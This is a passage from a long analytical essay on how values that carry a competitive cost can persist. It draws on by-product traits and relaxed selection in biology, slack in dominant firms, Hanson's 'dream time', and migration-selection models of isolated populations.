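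Assadi gives no rates, but the arithmetic supports him when the advantage is small. Suppose an institution adds half a percentage point to a country's yearly growth, and that countries with it produce 10% of the world's output. After 50 years of this advantage, their share would be only 12.5%. Reaching 90% would take almost 900 years, so even a technological plateau would have to be long for them to get there. It would take less time if other countries copied the institution.

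However, change does not protect a value that is equally disadvantageous at every level of technology, because its odds of surviving keep falling whatever happens to other practices. Assadi's argument works for institutions that help at one time and hinder at another, but less well for plain generosity or art.

New technology can also strengthen selection. Farming, for example, gave its users a large enough advantage to displace nearly everyone else. Change is also dangerous for a population that cannot keep up. Felsenstein argued that spreading a new improvement places no burden on a population in stable surroundings, and that the burden arises when the surroundings change and make the common variant harmful. If this happens too often, the population dies out before selection can catch up. A moving optimum therefore gives competitors slack only while they can survive being poorly adapted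 and their rivals are about equally out of date.

### What cheaper computation would change

Prediction and copying most directly reduce the losses from testing designs. An engineer can reject a thousand bridges on a computer without building them, so nobody dies in the ones that would have collapsed. Competitors can avoid the deaths Haldane counted when they can predict which design is better and adopt it, or copy one from a rival.

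A faster computer helps little when the climb is exponentially long. If each additional part doubles the number of steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more parts. Better methods can help far more. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructs landscapes with few interactions between parts on which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. A program that can read the pattern of interactions can find the best design on such landscapes efficiently, using known methods that don't require climbing. So some of the hardest landscapes for evolution are easy for a designer who understands how the parts fit together. Landscapes with dense interactions would remain hard for computers too if the conjecture behind Kaznatcheev's general result is true.

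Satisficing also loses more when search is cheaper. If waiting for each offer costs the house seller $5 instead of $500, her best standard rises to $299,000, and a standard of $280,000 loses her about $9,000 instead of $2,500. More computing power doesn't end the regress, because an agent still has to stop somewhere, but it lets the agent stop closer to the optimum.

Other parts of the search depend on events outside the computer. A better firm still has to build factories and win customers before it displaces a worse one. Testing whether a constitution lasts a century may take a century, unless a model is good enough to replace the trial. Rivals who also compute faster will change the conditions faster. Cheaper computation could therefore affect Assadi's argument in both directions, by speeding up technological change while there is still something to discover and by bringing the plateau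 closer.

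## Traits that persist without being selected for

A trait can persist without being selected for if it is linked to a useful trait, or if it was once useful and has not yet disappeared. Human values that do nothing for reproduction could have survived in either way. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about how common such traits are, and have studied how fast a trait decays once it stops being useful.

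### The spandrels of San Marco

"The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979), by the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, opens with the church of St Mark's in Venice, whose domes rest on rounded arches. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. A dome on arches always leaves such spaces, and artists later filled them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold them.

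Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of the visitor's mistake. They criticized the "adaptationist programme", the practice of dividing an organism into separate traits and explaining each as the best available solution to some problem. When one explanation failed, its supporters tended to look for another of the same sort.

The paper offered five alternatives. Drift can establish a trait. A trait can be a by-product of selection on another trait that shares its genes or grows with it. An organism can come to suit its surroundings without genetic change, as when a coral grows into a shape that fits the local current. Several solutions may be equally good, in which case the one a species has depends on its history. For example, Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and most African ones have two, but neither number is necessarily better. Finally, a part that arose for structural reasons can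 acquire a use later, as the spandrels did. Gould and Lewontin also stressed developmental constraint, meaning that the way a body grows makes some changes easy and others nearly impossible.

By-products matter most for costly values. Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* repeats the philosopher Tim Lewens's example of an animal that runs on its hind legs and never uses its forelimbs. Long hind legs make it faster and long forelimbs get in its way, but its limbs grow together, so all four are long or all four are short. If speed matters enough, selection removes the short-limbed animals, and every survivor has long forelimbs that hinder it. A costly value could persist in the same way if whatever makes a competitor effective also produces the value.

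The biologist Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that all the alternatives ultimately depended on natural selection, and so belonged to the adaptationist programme. But drift does not depend on selection, and by-products depend only on selection for another trait, which was Gould and Lewontin's point. In Lewens's animal, selection favours the hind legs, and the forelimbs are a by-product. Mayr's better argument was that asking what an organ was for had been the basis of every advance in physiology for centuries.

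The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), arguing that biology could not do without adaptationist thinking and that biologists puzzled by an apparently bad design had repeatedly found they had underestimated it. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, answers that claims about what science cannot do have a terrible record. Kant said in 1790 that no Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by natural laws, and Darwin proved him wrong within seventy years.

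Dennett did not think every trait was an adaptation. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he called the "strict" adaptationist a caricature that Gould had invented. Another letter to the same magazine, defending evolutionary psychology, listed art, music, religion, science and dreams among the activities that the field's most popular view treats as by-products. In 2012, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* described constraints and spandrels as normal textbook biology. The two sides therefore agree that by-products exist, but disagree about how common they are and whether biologists should start by looking for them.

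### The version that bears on values

Godfrey-Smith separates three claims that these arguments tend to mix. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful and widespread that it explains most of what evolution produces. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology, and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism holds that looking for adaptations is a good way to organise research. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. On Godfrey-Smith's reading, Richard Dawkins mostly defends the explanatory claim. He has little at stake in the empirical one, because even if selection explained only 1% of genetic change, that 1% would still have produced eyes and wings.

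Only the empirical form of adaptationism bears on whether costly values survive. Someone who thinks that explaining eyes is biology's central problem can still regard the love of music as an accident, and a researcher who begins every study by looking for a function may find none. Downes (2015) argues in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design* that evolutionary psychologists' adaptationism is closest to the explanatory kind. If he is right, much of the dispute over their field has little to do with how long human values will last.

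Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed a test of the empirical claim in 1994. For each of many traits, biologists would build one model that contains only selection and another that also contains drift, mutation, migration and constraints. If the first predicts the trait about as well as the second, selection is a sufficient explanation. Godfrey-Smith would also compare the selection model with equally simple models built on drift or development, since one of these might predict the trait just as well. He would compare species too. If an animal resembles distant relatives that live as it does more than close relatives that live differently, selection has outweighed shared ancestry.

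Novick objects that success in Orzack and Sober's test would show only that selection had picked the best available variant. It would not explain why better variants were unavailable. This omission is serious for costly values, because empirical adaptationism could be true in Orzack and Sober's sense even if every competitor bore a cost. Lewens's animal, for example, has four long limbs because its limbs are linked, although the long forelimbs are a handicap. A selection-only model that takes the link as given predicts this perfectly. The truth of empirical adaptationism would threaten costly values only if variants without them were also available.

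### After the use has gone

Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a selection pressure that used to maintain a trait. Eyes are under relaxed selection in a dark cave, and so are defences on an island without predators. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) reviews what happens to such traits. A trait may persist because it has other uses. In tammar wallabies, for example, the presence of even one kind of predator can maintain behaviour that evolved against several. If the trait has no other use, its fate depends on how much it reduces fitness, on mutation and drift, and on its links to other traits.

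Some disadvantages of a trait exist even while it is useful. An organ always takes energy to grow and run, but its benefit can outweigh this. Other disadvantages appear only in a new environment. Sticklebacks that move from the sea into lakes need less armour because they meet fewer predatory fish, and the armour slows their growth in fresh water but not in salt water. Selection quickly removes a trait with a large disadvantage of either kind once the trait is no longer useful.

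A trait that neither helps nor harms an organism still decays, because mutations damage it and selection no longer removes the damage. Trembling aspen clones spread by sprouting from their roots and can live for a very long time without needing seeds. Lahti and colleagues cite an estimate, based on counts of healthy pollen, that a clone's sexual fitness falls by 0.01% to 0.1% a year. At those rates it would halve in roughly 700 to 7,000 years.

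Several cave populations of the Mexican tetra, a small river fish, have lost their eyes. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015), Damian Moran and colleagues calculated that vision, including the eyes and the part of the brain that serves them, uses 15% of resting metabolism in a 1-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), Moran, Softley and Warrant found that cavefish also save energy by lacking a daily rise in metabolism, and use 27% less than surface fish as a result.

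Saving energy gives a selective advantage only if food limits survival or breeding, so the percentage of energy saved cannot be used directly as a selection coefficient. But if having eyes reduced a fish's number of offspring by just a tenth of the lower figure, or 0.5%, fish with eyes would fall from half of a cave population to 1% in about 920 generations.

Whether this is why the eyes disappeared is not fully settled. Horst Wilkens argued for about fifty years that mutation and drift were enough to explain the loss, mainly because eye size varies so much in hybrids and in fish that entered caves recently. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, answer that other processes can also raise variation, and that most tests have looked for only selection or only neutral mutation. They think both contributed. They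 also mention that Charles Breder, who knew the caves well, doubted that the fish were short of food, although darkness makes any food harder to find. Opinion has moved towards selection, and according to Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes*, most researchers now agree that losing unneeded eyes brings some advantage.

Cavefish may have gone blind partly as a by-product of selection for more taste buds. Increased activity of one developmental signal produces the extra taste buds and also kills the lens of the eye. Selection for one trait can therefore eliminate a linked trait as well as preserve it.

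Ground squirrels provide the contrasting case. Lahti and colleagues compare two defences against rattlesnakes in populations that live where there are no snakes.

| Population | Time without snakes | Resistance to venom | Recognition of snakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe | about 70,000 years | almost gone | kept |
| Arctic ground squirrels | about 3 million years | gone | gone |

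The Tahoe squirrels still throw sand at rattlesnakes. If a squirrel generation lasts two years and 1% of the animals lacked this response at the start, a fitness disadvantage of only 0.03% would have made the response rare by now. So either the disadvantage was smaller than that, or very few squirrels without the response arose, or something else maintained it. The first explanation is plausible, because a squirrel that never sees a snake uses no energy reacting to one. Lahti and colleagues also suggest "buttressing pleiotropy", in which a useful trait maintains an unused one because the two share genes or development. For example, the nerves that squirrels use to recognise snakes may have other functions. When they wrote, nobody had demonstrated buttressing pleiotropy directly in a natural population.

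They also warned that biologists had measured too few costs to test whether costlier traits disappear faster in the wild. The cavefish and the squirrels fit that prediction, but they are not a random sample. Experiments give the prediction some support. In *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, Hall and Colegrave kept bacteria where swimming was useless and found that the ability decayed at different rates in different conditions, as they expected if the cost of the ability varied between conditions.

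A trait's disadvantages can also shrink over time. In one population of potato beetles, a drawback of insecticide resistance shrank between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genes had adjusted to the resistance. A value that puts its holders at a disadvantage might likewise hinder them less as they arrange the rest of their lives around it, which would weaken the pressure to drop it.

### Desires that used to track reproduction

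In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) ask why people want food and sex when, in evolutionary terms, these matter only for the offspring they help to produce. They answer that people have too few offspring to learn from. Suppose one way of living yields two children with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while a worse way reverses these chances. Someone who tries each once and keeps whichever produced more children, tossing a coin if they tie, will settle on the worse one a third of the time, while someone born with a taste for the better one will always choose it.

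The learner averages 14/9 children, nearly 7% fewer than the 5/3 averaged by the person with the inborn taste. At that rate, learners would fall from half the population to 1% in about 67 generations. The inborn taste wins because it reflects the results of a great many ancestors' lives.

Natural selection shaped human desires only under the conditions our ancestors lived in. The desire for sex led to children until contraception separated the two, and the desire for sweetness led to calories until chemists made sweeteners. The desires remain because selection shaped what people want without giving most of them any wish to maximise their descendants. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Fake Optimization Criteria* that genetic fitness was natural selection's only criterion, yet people making moral judgements disregard it whenever it conflicts with love, beauty or fairness.

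The origin of music is disputed. Darwin thought it began as courtship, and later writers have suggested that it soothes infants or binds groups together. The psychologist Steven Pinker compared it to cheesecake, which people did not evolve to eat but enjoy because it concentrates the sugar and fat they did evolve to like. In his view, music stimulates faculties that exist for speech, emotion and the analysis of sound. Music's presence in every well-studied society is consistent with it being either selected for or a by-product of these faculties, which all people share.

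Curiosity is easier to explain as an adaptation, at least in part. Many animals explore, and what they learn about food and danger is worth the effort. Robson and Robalino's reasoning suggests that the desire to learn would be broad because selection could not specify in advance which local facts would be useful. Curiosity about prime numbers and distant galaxies would then be a by-product of a useful general desire, and hard to remove without damaging the rest of it.

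Concern for strangers is the most disputed of the three. Helping can earn a return favour or a good reputation, and groups whose members help one another may outlast other groups. These benefits do not easily explain an anonymous gift to people on another continent. On the by-product account, humans long lived among relatives and familiar partners, so a disposition to help anyone in distress seldom benefited strangers. Critics reply that foragers did meet strangers and often treated them with suspicion or violence, so people who could tell strangers from familiar partners should have done better.

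These explanations lead to different forecasts for music. If music still binds groups and so helps them compete, it isn't a costly value, and competition will tend to keep it. If it used to do this but no longer does, it is like the squirrels' fear of snakes. If it was always a by-product of hearing and speech, it will last as long as nobody can have those faculties without it.

### How safe that leaves a value

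Even if by-products and leftovers account for most of what people care about, that would not show that these values are safe. A count of surviving traits leaves out those that have already disappeared, and Culver and colleagues repeat an estimate that evolution has produced ten cases of loss or reduction for every case of elaboration.

Modern conditions are also recent. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago. If half of a population holds a motive that now leads to 10% fewer children, and children always share their parents' motives, 42% will still hold it after three generations. It would take about 1,100 years for the share to fall to 1%. Teaching and imitation could make the real decline much faster or slower, but three generations are too few to show whether such a motive will last. A direct wish for children may have led to few extra births when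 sex led to children anyway, but it is now an advantage.

A value linked to something useful can last much longer, and even a very costly trait might persist this way. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model in which the large human brain is a by-product of selection on follicles in the ovary. In the model, selection on brain size itself is usually positive in early human ancestors and slightly negative by the time of modern humans. But Lahti and colleagues point out that any cost favours variants that break the link. In Lewens's example of a running animal, a single mutation that shortened only the forelimbs would break it.

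Some links are harder to break, and selection may then remove only part of a trait. Cavefish embryos still begin to build eyes, but the cells start to die about a day later. The biologist Misty Riddle told Knowable Magazine that this waste may be unavoidable, because the eye and the brain develop together at first. Similarly, a love of play could survive in children, who need it to learn, but disappear in adults.

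## Surplus held by dominant firms and rich societies

A competitor that is far enough ahead can keep a costly value even when its rivals are close by and selection is strong. Suppose a company earns a 5% return on its capital and would grow by 5% a year if it reinvested everything, while its rivals grow by 3%. It can spend 2% of its capital each year, or 40% of its income, on a free museum and still grow as fast as they do. But it gives up the chance to pull ahead, since 50 years of full reinvestment would have increased its size relative to its rivals 2.6-fold.

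The company has this freedom only while it keeps its lead. If rivals copy half of its advantage, spending on the museum makes the company fall behind by a percentage point a year. A rival with the same advantage and no museum will also outgrow the company, just as investors who reinvest everything outgrow generous ones.

### Whether markets select for maximum profit

Economists have long disagreed about how strongly competition disadvantages firms that do not maximise profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) pointed out that no firm can know in advance which choice will earn the most, because each choice could turn out well or badly. He proposed studying which firms survive rather than what they intend. A firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its motives, and it makes a profit if it does better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a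 race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Firms throughout an industry can therefore keep costly values as long as no existing competitor or new entrant operates without them.

Luck can also keep a firm alive for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and around a dozen after a thousand. A firm's survival for a century is therefore poor evidence that it is well run, unless we know how many firms started with it.

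Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that happen to behave that way prosper and expand while the others lose resources. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a review of the debate, quotes his one exception, which is that a failing business can survive if someone adds resources from outside. That exception covers a rich owner who pays for a newspaper's losses. Stephen Enke had already limited the argument in 1951. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports that he expected only profit maximisers to survive in the long run where firms actively compete, but did not expect this where each firm has its own monopoly.

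The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim with explicit models in his 1964 dissertation. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, traces part of Winter's criticism to Edith Penrose, who had objected in 1952 that selection takes time and so can act only on firms that behave consistently. If a firm gives money away one year and keeps it the next, the market cannot select for or against generosity. Winter therefore distinguished a firm's rule from the action the rule produces. In his model, profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink until every survivor just breaks even. Some survivors may follow rules that do not maximise profit, provided the rules lead to the right action at the current price. A shop that always adds 25% to its costs, for example, may charge the same price as it would if it carefully calculated how to maximise profit. Competition then favours neither method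 until conditions change.

Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that Friedman's conclusion turned out to depend on several unstated assumptions, including one about prices. If prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, firms that maximise profit accumulate earnings fastest and come to dominate. But as firms grow, they change prices, and this can change which kind of firm is most profitable. Blume and Easley (2002) showed that the process may then never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

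Maximising profit can also make a firm less likely to survive. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled a firm with uncertain earnings whose owner decides how much to pay out. An owner who maximises the expected value of all dividends, counting later ones for less, never leaves more than a certain amount in the firm. A run of losses is certain to use up that reserve eventually, and the firm then fails. If the chance of such a run were 1% a year, about one firm in 150 would last 500 years. Owners who keep more in reserve earn less for themselves, but their firms may survive forever. A family firm whose owner leaves money in it out of sentiment could therefore outlast one whose owner cares only about dividends.

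Financial markets might still enforce Friedman's conclusion by refusing money to firms that waste it. This works if investors judge firms correctly. Bhui and colleagues explain why others may not correct investors' mistakes. Betting against an overvalued company takes money and time, and if the price keeps rising, the person betting against it can go bankrupt before being proved right. Some well-informed traders do better to buy along with the crowd and sell before the fall. A fashionable company can thus pay for its founder's enthusiasms with other people's money for years. (Which investors survive is a separate question, and depends partly on their patience.)

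### How far apart firms are

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that markets do not quickly eliminate every firm that falls short of the best. Chad Syverson's 2011 review, *What Determines Productivity?*, reported that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios above five in China and India.

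A ratio of 1.92 could mean a great deal of slack. Suppose both plants sell at the same price and pay the same prices for labour and materials, and the less productive one just breaks even. The more productive plant's costs are then only 52% of its revenue, and its owners could spend the other 48% as they liked. Real plants have less slack, because productive ones often pay higher wages and some of the measured gap reflects unmeasured differences in the quality of machines or the skill of workers.

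Most surveys also record a plant's revenue rather than the quantity it produces, so a plant that can charge more looks more productive. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) by studying eleven simple products, including white bread, cardboard boxes, block ice and ready-mixed concrete, for which the American census also recorded quantities. Plants that were physically more efficient charged lower prices on average. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more, so survival followed profitability more closely than productivity.

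If a bakery's loyal customers will pay 10% more than its rivals charge for a similar loaf, the bakery can spend 10% more on making each loaf and keep the same profit margin. It might do so because its bakers prefer to shape the loaves by hand. Selection acts on the difference between price and cost, so a bakery that can charge more can survive with less efficient methods.

Competition does reduce slack, though not necessarily by closing firms. Concrete hardens in transit, so each plant serves a small area, and Syverson found that plants in areas with more construction were more productive on average and more alike. He attributed this to selection, since customers with more plants to choose from can stop buying from the worst. Matthew Backus studied the same industry in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (2020) and found no sign that inefficient plants closed more often, or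 lost more business to efficient ones, where competition was stronger. Instead, plants seemed to become more productive when they faced more competition. If Backus is right, competition leads firms to give up much of their slack long before it would bankrupt them.

Slack in American business may also have become more concentrated. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power* (2020) that the average listed company charged 21% above marginal cost in 1980 and 61% above it in 2016. Markups rose sharply at the top but did not change at the median company. Profit is a better guide to slack, because part of the markup pays for overheads such as research and head offices. The paper estimates that profit rose from 1% of sales to 8%. The size of the rise in markups is disputed. James Traina found that most of it disappears if spending on marketing and management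 counts as a production cost.

### What firms do when nobody threatens them

John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", meaning that a monopolist may prefer an easier time to maximum profit. In 1966, Harvey Leibenstein named the resulting waste X-inefficiency, the gap between what a firm produces and what it could produce from the same inputs. One of his examples was a pair of Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years, workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other. Then new managers took over the worse refinery, and it improved rapidly with the same workforce.

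James Schmitz studied a more dramatic case in *What Determines Productivity? Lessons from the Dramatic Recovery of the U.S. and Canadian Iron Ore Industries* (2005). Mines around the Great Lakes had supplied the region's steelmakers for nearly a century without foreign competition. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago for much less than the local price. Output per worker at the American and Canadian mines had barely changed in the previous decade, but within a few years it doubled, and output per unit of materials rose by more than half. Schmitz attributes most of the gains to changes in working practices. The mines had employed more people than they needed, and rules about who could do which job had left machines idle awaiting repair.

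The mines could have made these changes at any time, but did so only when their survival was at stake. Their slack had lasted for decades, then disappeared within a few years. A crisis also raises average productivity by closing the least productive mines, but Schmitz found that this explained little of the improvement.

Even when a firm has rivals, its managers can have slack if the owners cannot easily replace them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan examined what managers do with that slack in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). Between 1985 and 1991, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare factories owned by protected and unprotected companies in the same place and year. Local booms and slumps therefore could not explain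 differences between the two groups.

Protected managers paid their workers more, especially white-collar staff. They closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and both productivity and profits fell. These managers seemed to want to avoid trouble, whereas a common theory held that managers left to themselves would build empires. The differences were modest. In an earlier paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that wages rose by 1% to 2%.

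Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found in 2010 that antitakeover laws reduced profits only in industries with little competition. In more competitive industries, pressure from rivals apparently kept managers careful even when owners could not. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry questioned the whole comparison in 2018. Companies already had other defences against takeovers, and court rulings changed how well these worked at about the same time, so it may be hard to tell from the laws alone which managers were safe.

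Size can protect a firm too. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by William Barnett, who argued that large organisations survive partly because of institutional advantages that small ones lack. These advantages let a large firm last without the competitive strength that a small firm needs. Barnett predicted that large survivors would be weaker competitors than their size suggests, and his data supported this prediction.

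### Whose values the surplus serves

Whoever controls a firm decides how to use its slack, and the owners may have ethical aims of their own. Chicago Booth's *Where Friedman was wrong* describes Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's view that shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for free-range chicken or fair-trade coffee and may want their companies to do the same. Friedman argued that a company should make as much money as it can and let shareholders give it away. Hart and Zingales reply that this is inefficient when preventing harm costs less than repairing it. If a factory can avoid a spill for $1 million and cleaning it up would cost $10 million, even generous shareholders would rather receive $1 million less in dividends than pay for the cleanup.

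In the takeover study, the surplus went to managers who wanted fewer difficult decisions and to their better-paid colleagues. At the iron mines, much of it went to workers as jobs and an easier workday. Slack preserves prejudice as readily as generosity, since both cost money. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan found in 2001 that when American states allowed more competition between banks, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by only 3%. The protected banks had been sharing their extra income mainly with men.

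Some slack may serve nobody. Leibenstein thought that firms could waste effort without anyone having chosen to. George Stigler objected in 1976 that when workers produce less than they could, they are producing something else, such as leisure, which economists fail to count. His point fits the iron mines, where the old rules protected jobs, but fits less well where one department duplicates another's paperwork and both resent it. Whether a firm's slack preserves something of value depends on whether anyone there would miss the waste.

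Slack can also come from a firm's owners. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that many people open restaurants for reasons other than money, which makes it very hard for any restaurant to earn a profit. An owner who accepts a low income for the pleasure of running a bistro can undercut one who expects a normal return. The profit-seeker leaves and the costly value survives, but the bistro's owner pays for it with savings or a lower standard of living. Like the rich man's newspaper, the restaurant lasts as long as the outside money does.

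### The dream time

Robin Hanson thinks whole societies now have this kind of freedom. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he describes the present as a brief period in which people can act on strange beliefs and unhelpful values without suffering much for it. For most of history, a family that made serious mistakes went hungry. Income has recently grown faster than population, and the resulting wealth protects people from their mistakes. Hanson's main example is that rich people have far fewer children than they could afford.

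He gives several reasons why people use their surplus as they do. Human instincts evolved in small bands, where stored food rotted and the best investment in good times was a reputation or an ally. People therefore respond to plenty by spending more on charity, leisure, medicine and politics, and modern conditions keep triggering this response. Specialists also make stories, drugs and arguments far more potent than any our ancestors encountered. His later post *Dreamtime Social Games* adds that secure groups award status less for usefulness and more for wit, taste and connections, citing Versailles, the Japanese court of *The Tale of Genji* and Google.

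If he is right, much of a rich society's surplus goes into rivalry among its members. A family that pays for a prestigious school to keep up with its neighbours cannot spend that money on what it loves. A society can therefore have plenty of slack against famine and foreign enemies even when competition among its members leaves them with little.

Hanson also calls both buying useless medicine and having small families delusions, though they are different. Paying for medicine that does not work is a mistake by the patient's own standards, while having two children instead of eight is a mistake only for someone who wants as many descendants as possible, and few people do. Wealth lets both behaviors persist, but better information would stop people from buying useless medicine without changing how many children they have.

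### Why subsistence might return

Hanson expects the dream time to end because economic growth must end. Even if income doubled only once a century, in about 23,000 years it would grow by a factor of 10^70, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, a Christian community in North America, have many more children than their neighbours. Unless a strong central power stops them, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy, and income per person will fall until it barely supports life. Hanson still expects our descendants to be basically happy.

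Assadi restates the argument more cautiously. If fixed resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must stop rising at some point, and population growth might then push it back down to subsistence. But income that had stopped rising would stay where it was unless the population kept growing, so a rich society with a stable population could stay rich.

Even a small group could use up a rich society's surplus if it kept growing. Suppose total output has stopped growing, average income is 20 times what people need to live, and 0.1% of the population belongs to a group that grows by 1% a year while the rest of the population stays constant. The group makes up half the population after about 700 years. After about 990 years, the population is 20 times its original size, and an equal share of output is just enough to live on. Settling other planets would delay this but not prevent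 it. The volume of space that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which means an eightfold increase between the years 10,000 and 20,000. A population growing by 1% a year would increase by a factor of about 10^43 in that time.

This assumes that children keep having large families, as their parents did. As in the Amish example, a group's growth can easily be cancelled by people leaving. But those who leave take the taste for small families with them, and a group that became better at keeping its children would grow faster. Over thousands of years, that favours the groups that lose the fewest members. Hanson's later forecast of a shrinking population is compatible with this if the groups that kept growing eventually replace the rest. In an interview for The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), he still suggested that civilisation may be in its dream time.

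A reader of *This is the Dream Time* rejected the assumption that people will be free to have as many children as they like. He argued that rulers will restrict reproduction where it causes them trouble, so crowded, poor regions will exist beside others whose inhabitants do not want children or are not allowed to have them. This is plausible within each region. But the crowded regions will send out settlers or armies if they can, so the other regions will stay rich only if they can defend their borders or agree on common limits. Assadi accordingly names three things that could prevent competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, and a large advantage for defenders.

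Property could also preserve some slack. The calculation above divides output equally, but if the slow-growing majority keeps its land and capital and leaves them to a few heirs, only the fast-growing group becomes poor. The heirs would be a tiny share of the population but could still own most of the world's wealth and spend it on whatever they valued. Their slack would depend on whether a much larger and hungrier population continued to respect their claim to that wealth.

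## Isolation and weak contact between competitors

A larger and hungrier population can take over only the land it can reach. If water, distance or a strong defence keeps rivals out, a population can survive with a disadvantage that would eliminate it elsewhere. A trait that helps its holders where they live can last indefinitely, even if a few immigrants who lack it keep arriving, but a trait that is a disadvantage everywhere lasts only until a fitter rival arrives and establishes itself.

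### When a trait helps at home

Suppose a trait gives islanders an advantage of s per generation, and newcomers from a mainland where nobody has the trait replace a share m of the islanders each generation. While the trait is rare, selection multiplies the number of holders by about (1 + s) and immigration multiplies it by (1 − m). The trait can recover from rarity if the product of these factors exceeds 1, which means m is less than s when both are small. Yeaman (2022), in *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation*, gives this threshold as the basic result for an island that receives immigrants from a continent.

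Below the threshold, the share of islanders with the trait settles at

1 − m(1 + s)/s.

With a 5% advantage, the trait stays at 98% of the population if newcomers replace 0.1% of the islanders per generation. Its share falls to 79% if they replace 1% and to 16% if they replace 4%, and the trait disappears if they replace 5%. Drift also matters on a small island, so selection has to exceed immigration by more than about 1/(4Ne).

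A trait that depends on many genes is harder to keep, because immigration acts on each gene separately. If twenty genes each raise local fitness by 0.5%, together they raise it by about 10%, but immigration of 1% can still remove them one by one.

Sachdeva (2022), in *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations*, analyses an effect that helps the islanders. An immigrant carries all of the mainland's unsuitable genes at once, so selection can remove them together before interbreeding separates them. Suppose that immigrants have half the fitness of residents, and that this disadvantage is spread over very many genes. Their children with residents carry half the unsuitable genes, their grandchildren a quarter, and so on, and each generation is somewhat less fit than residents. Multiplying the relative fitnesses of all these generations, starting with the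 immigrants, gives a quarter, so immigration has only a quarter of the effect that the number of newcomers would suggest. This protection weakens as mainland genes become common, because immigrants then differ less from residents. Local adaptation can therefore collapse abruptly when immigration rises slightly.

Immigration can hold back evolution in the wild. *Immigration counter‐acts local micro‐evolution of a major fitness component* describes a song sparrow population in which arriving birds offset the improvement that local selection would otherwise have produced. Bonnet and colleagues offered this as one explanation for why some populations show strong selection but do not grow.

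### When a trait is costly everywhere

A trait with no local advantage cannot withstand steady immigration, so only nearly complete isolation can protect it for long. If newcomers who lack the trait replace 1% of a population each generation, the trait's share halves in 69 generations, even if it puts its holders at no competitive disadvantage.

Suppose one fitter rival reaches an island every 1,000 years. If its advantage is 1%, it has a 2% chance of founding a lasting line, the same as any new variant with that advantage. It takes 50 arrivals on average for one to succeed, so the expected wait is 50,000 years, though there is a one in ten chance that it is under 5,300 years. Once established, the rival's descendants would still need hundreds of generations to become the majority.

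| Arrivals | Rival's advantage | Chance that each establishes itself | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 1% | 2% | 50,000 years |
| One per 1,000 years | 10% | 18% | 5,500 years |
| One per year | 1% | 2% | 50 years |

The last row shows how better ships can affect an island. Rivals may also arrive in groups. If a boat brings fifty of them and each has an independent 2% chance of founding a surviving line, the probability that at least one succeeds is 64%. Failed landings don't give lasting protection. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) points out that an island cannot permanently lose a variant that immigrants keep bringing.

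A value lasts longer when held in many isolated places than in only one. If a hundred islands each had the odds in the table's first row, about two would still be free of rivals after 200,000 years.

However, isolation does nothing about rivals who arise at home, like the sect that gave up art on the rats' island.

### Island animals and glacial refuges

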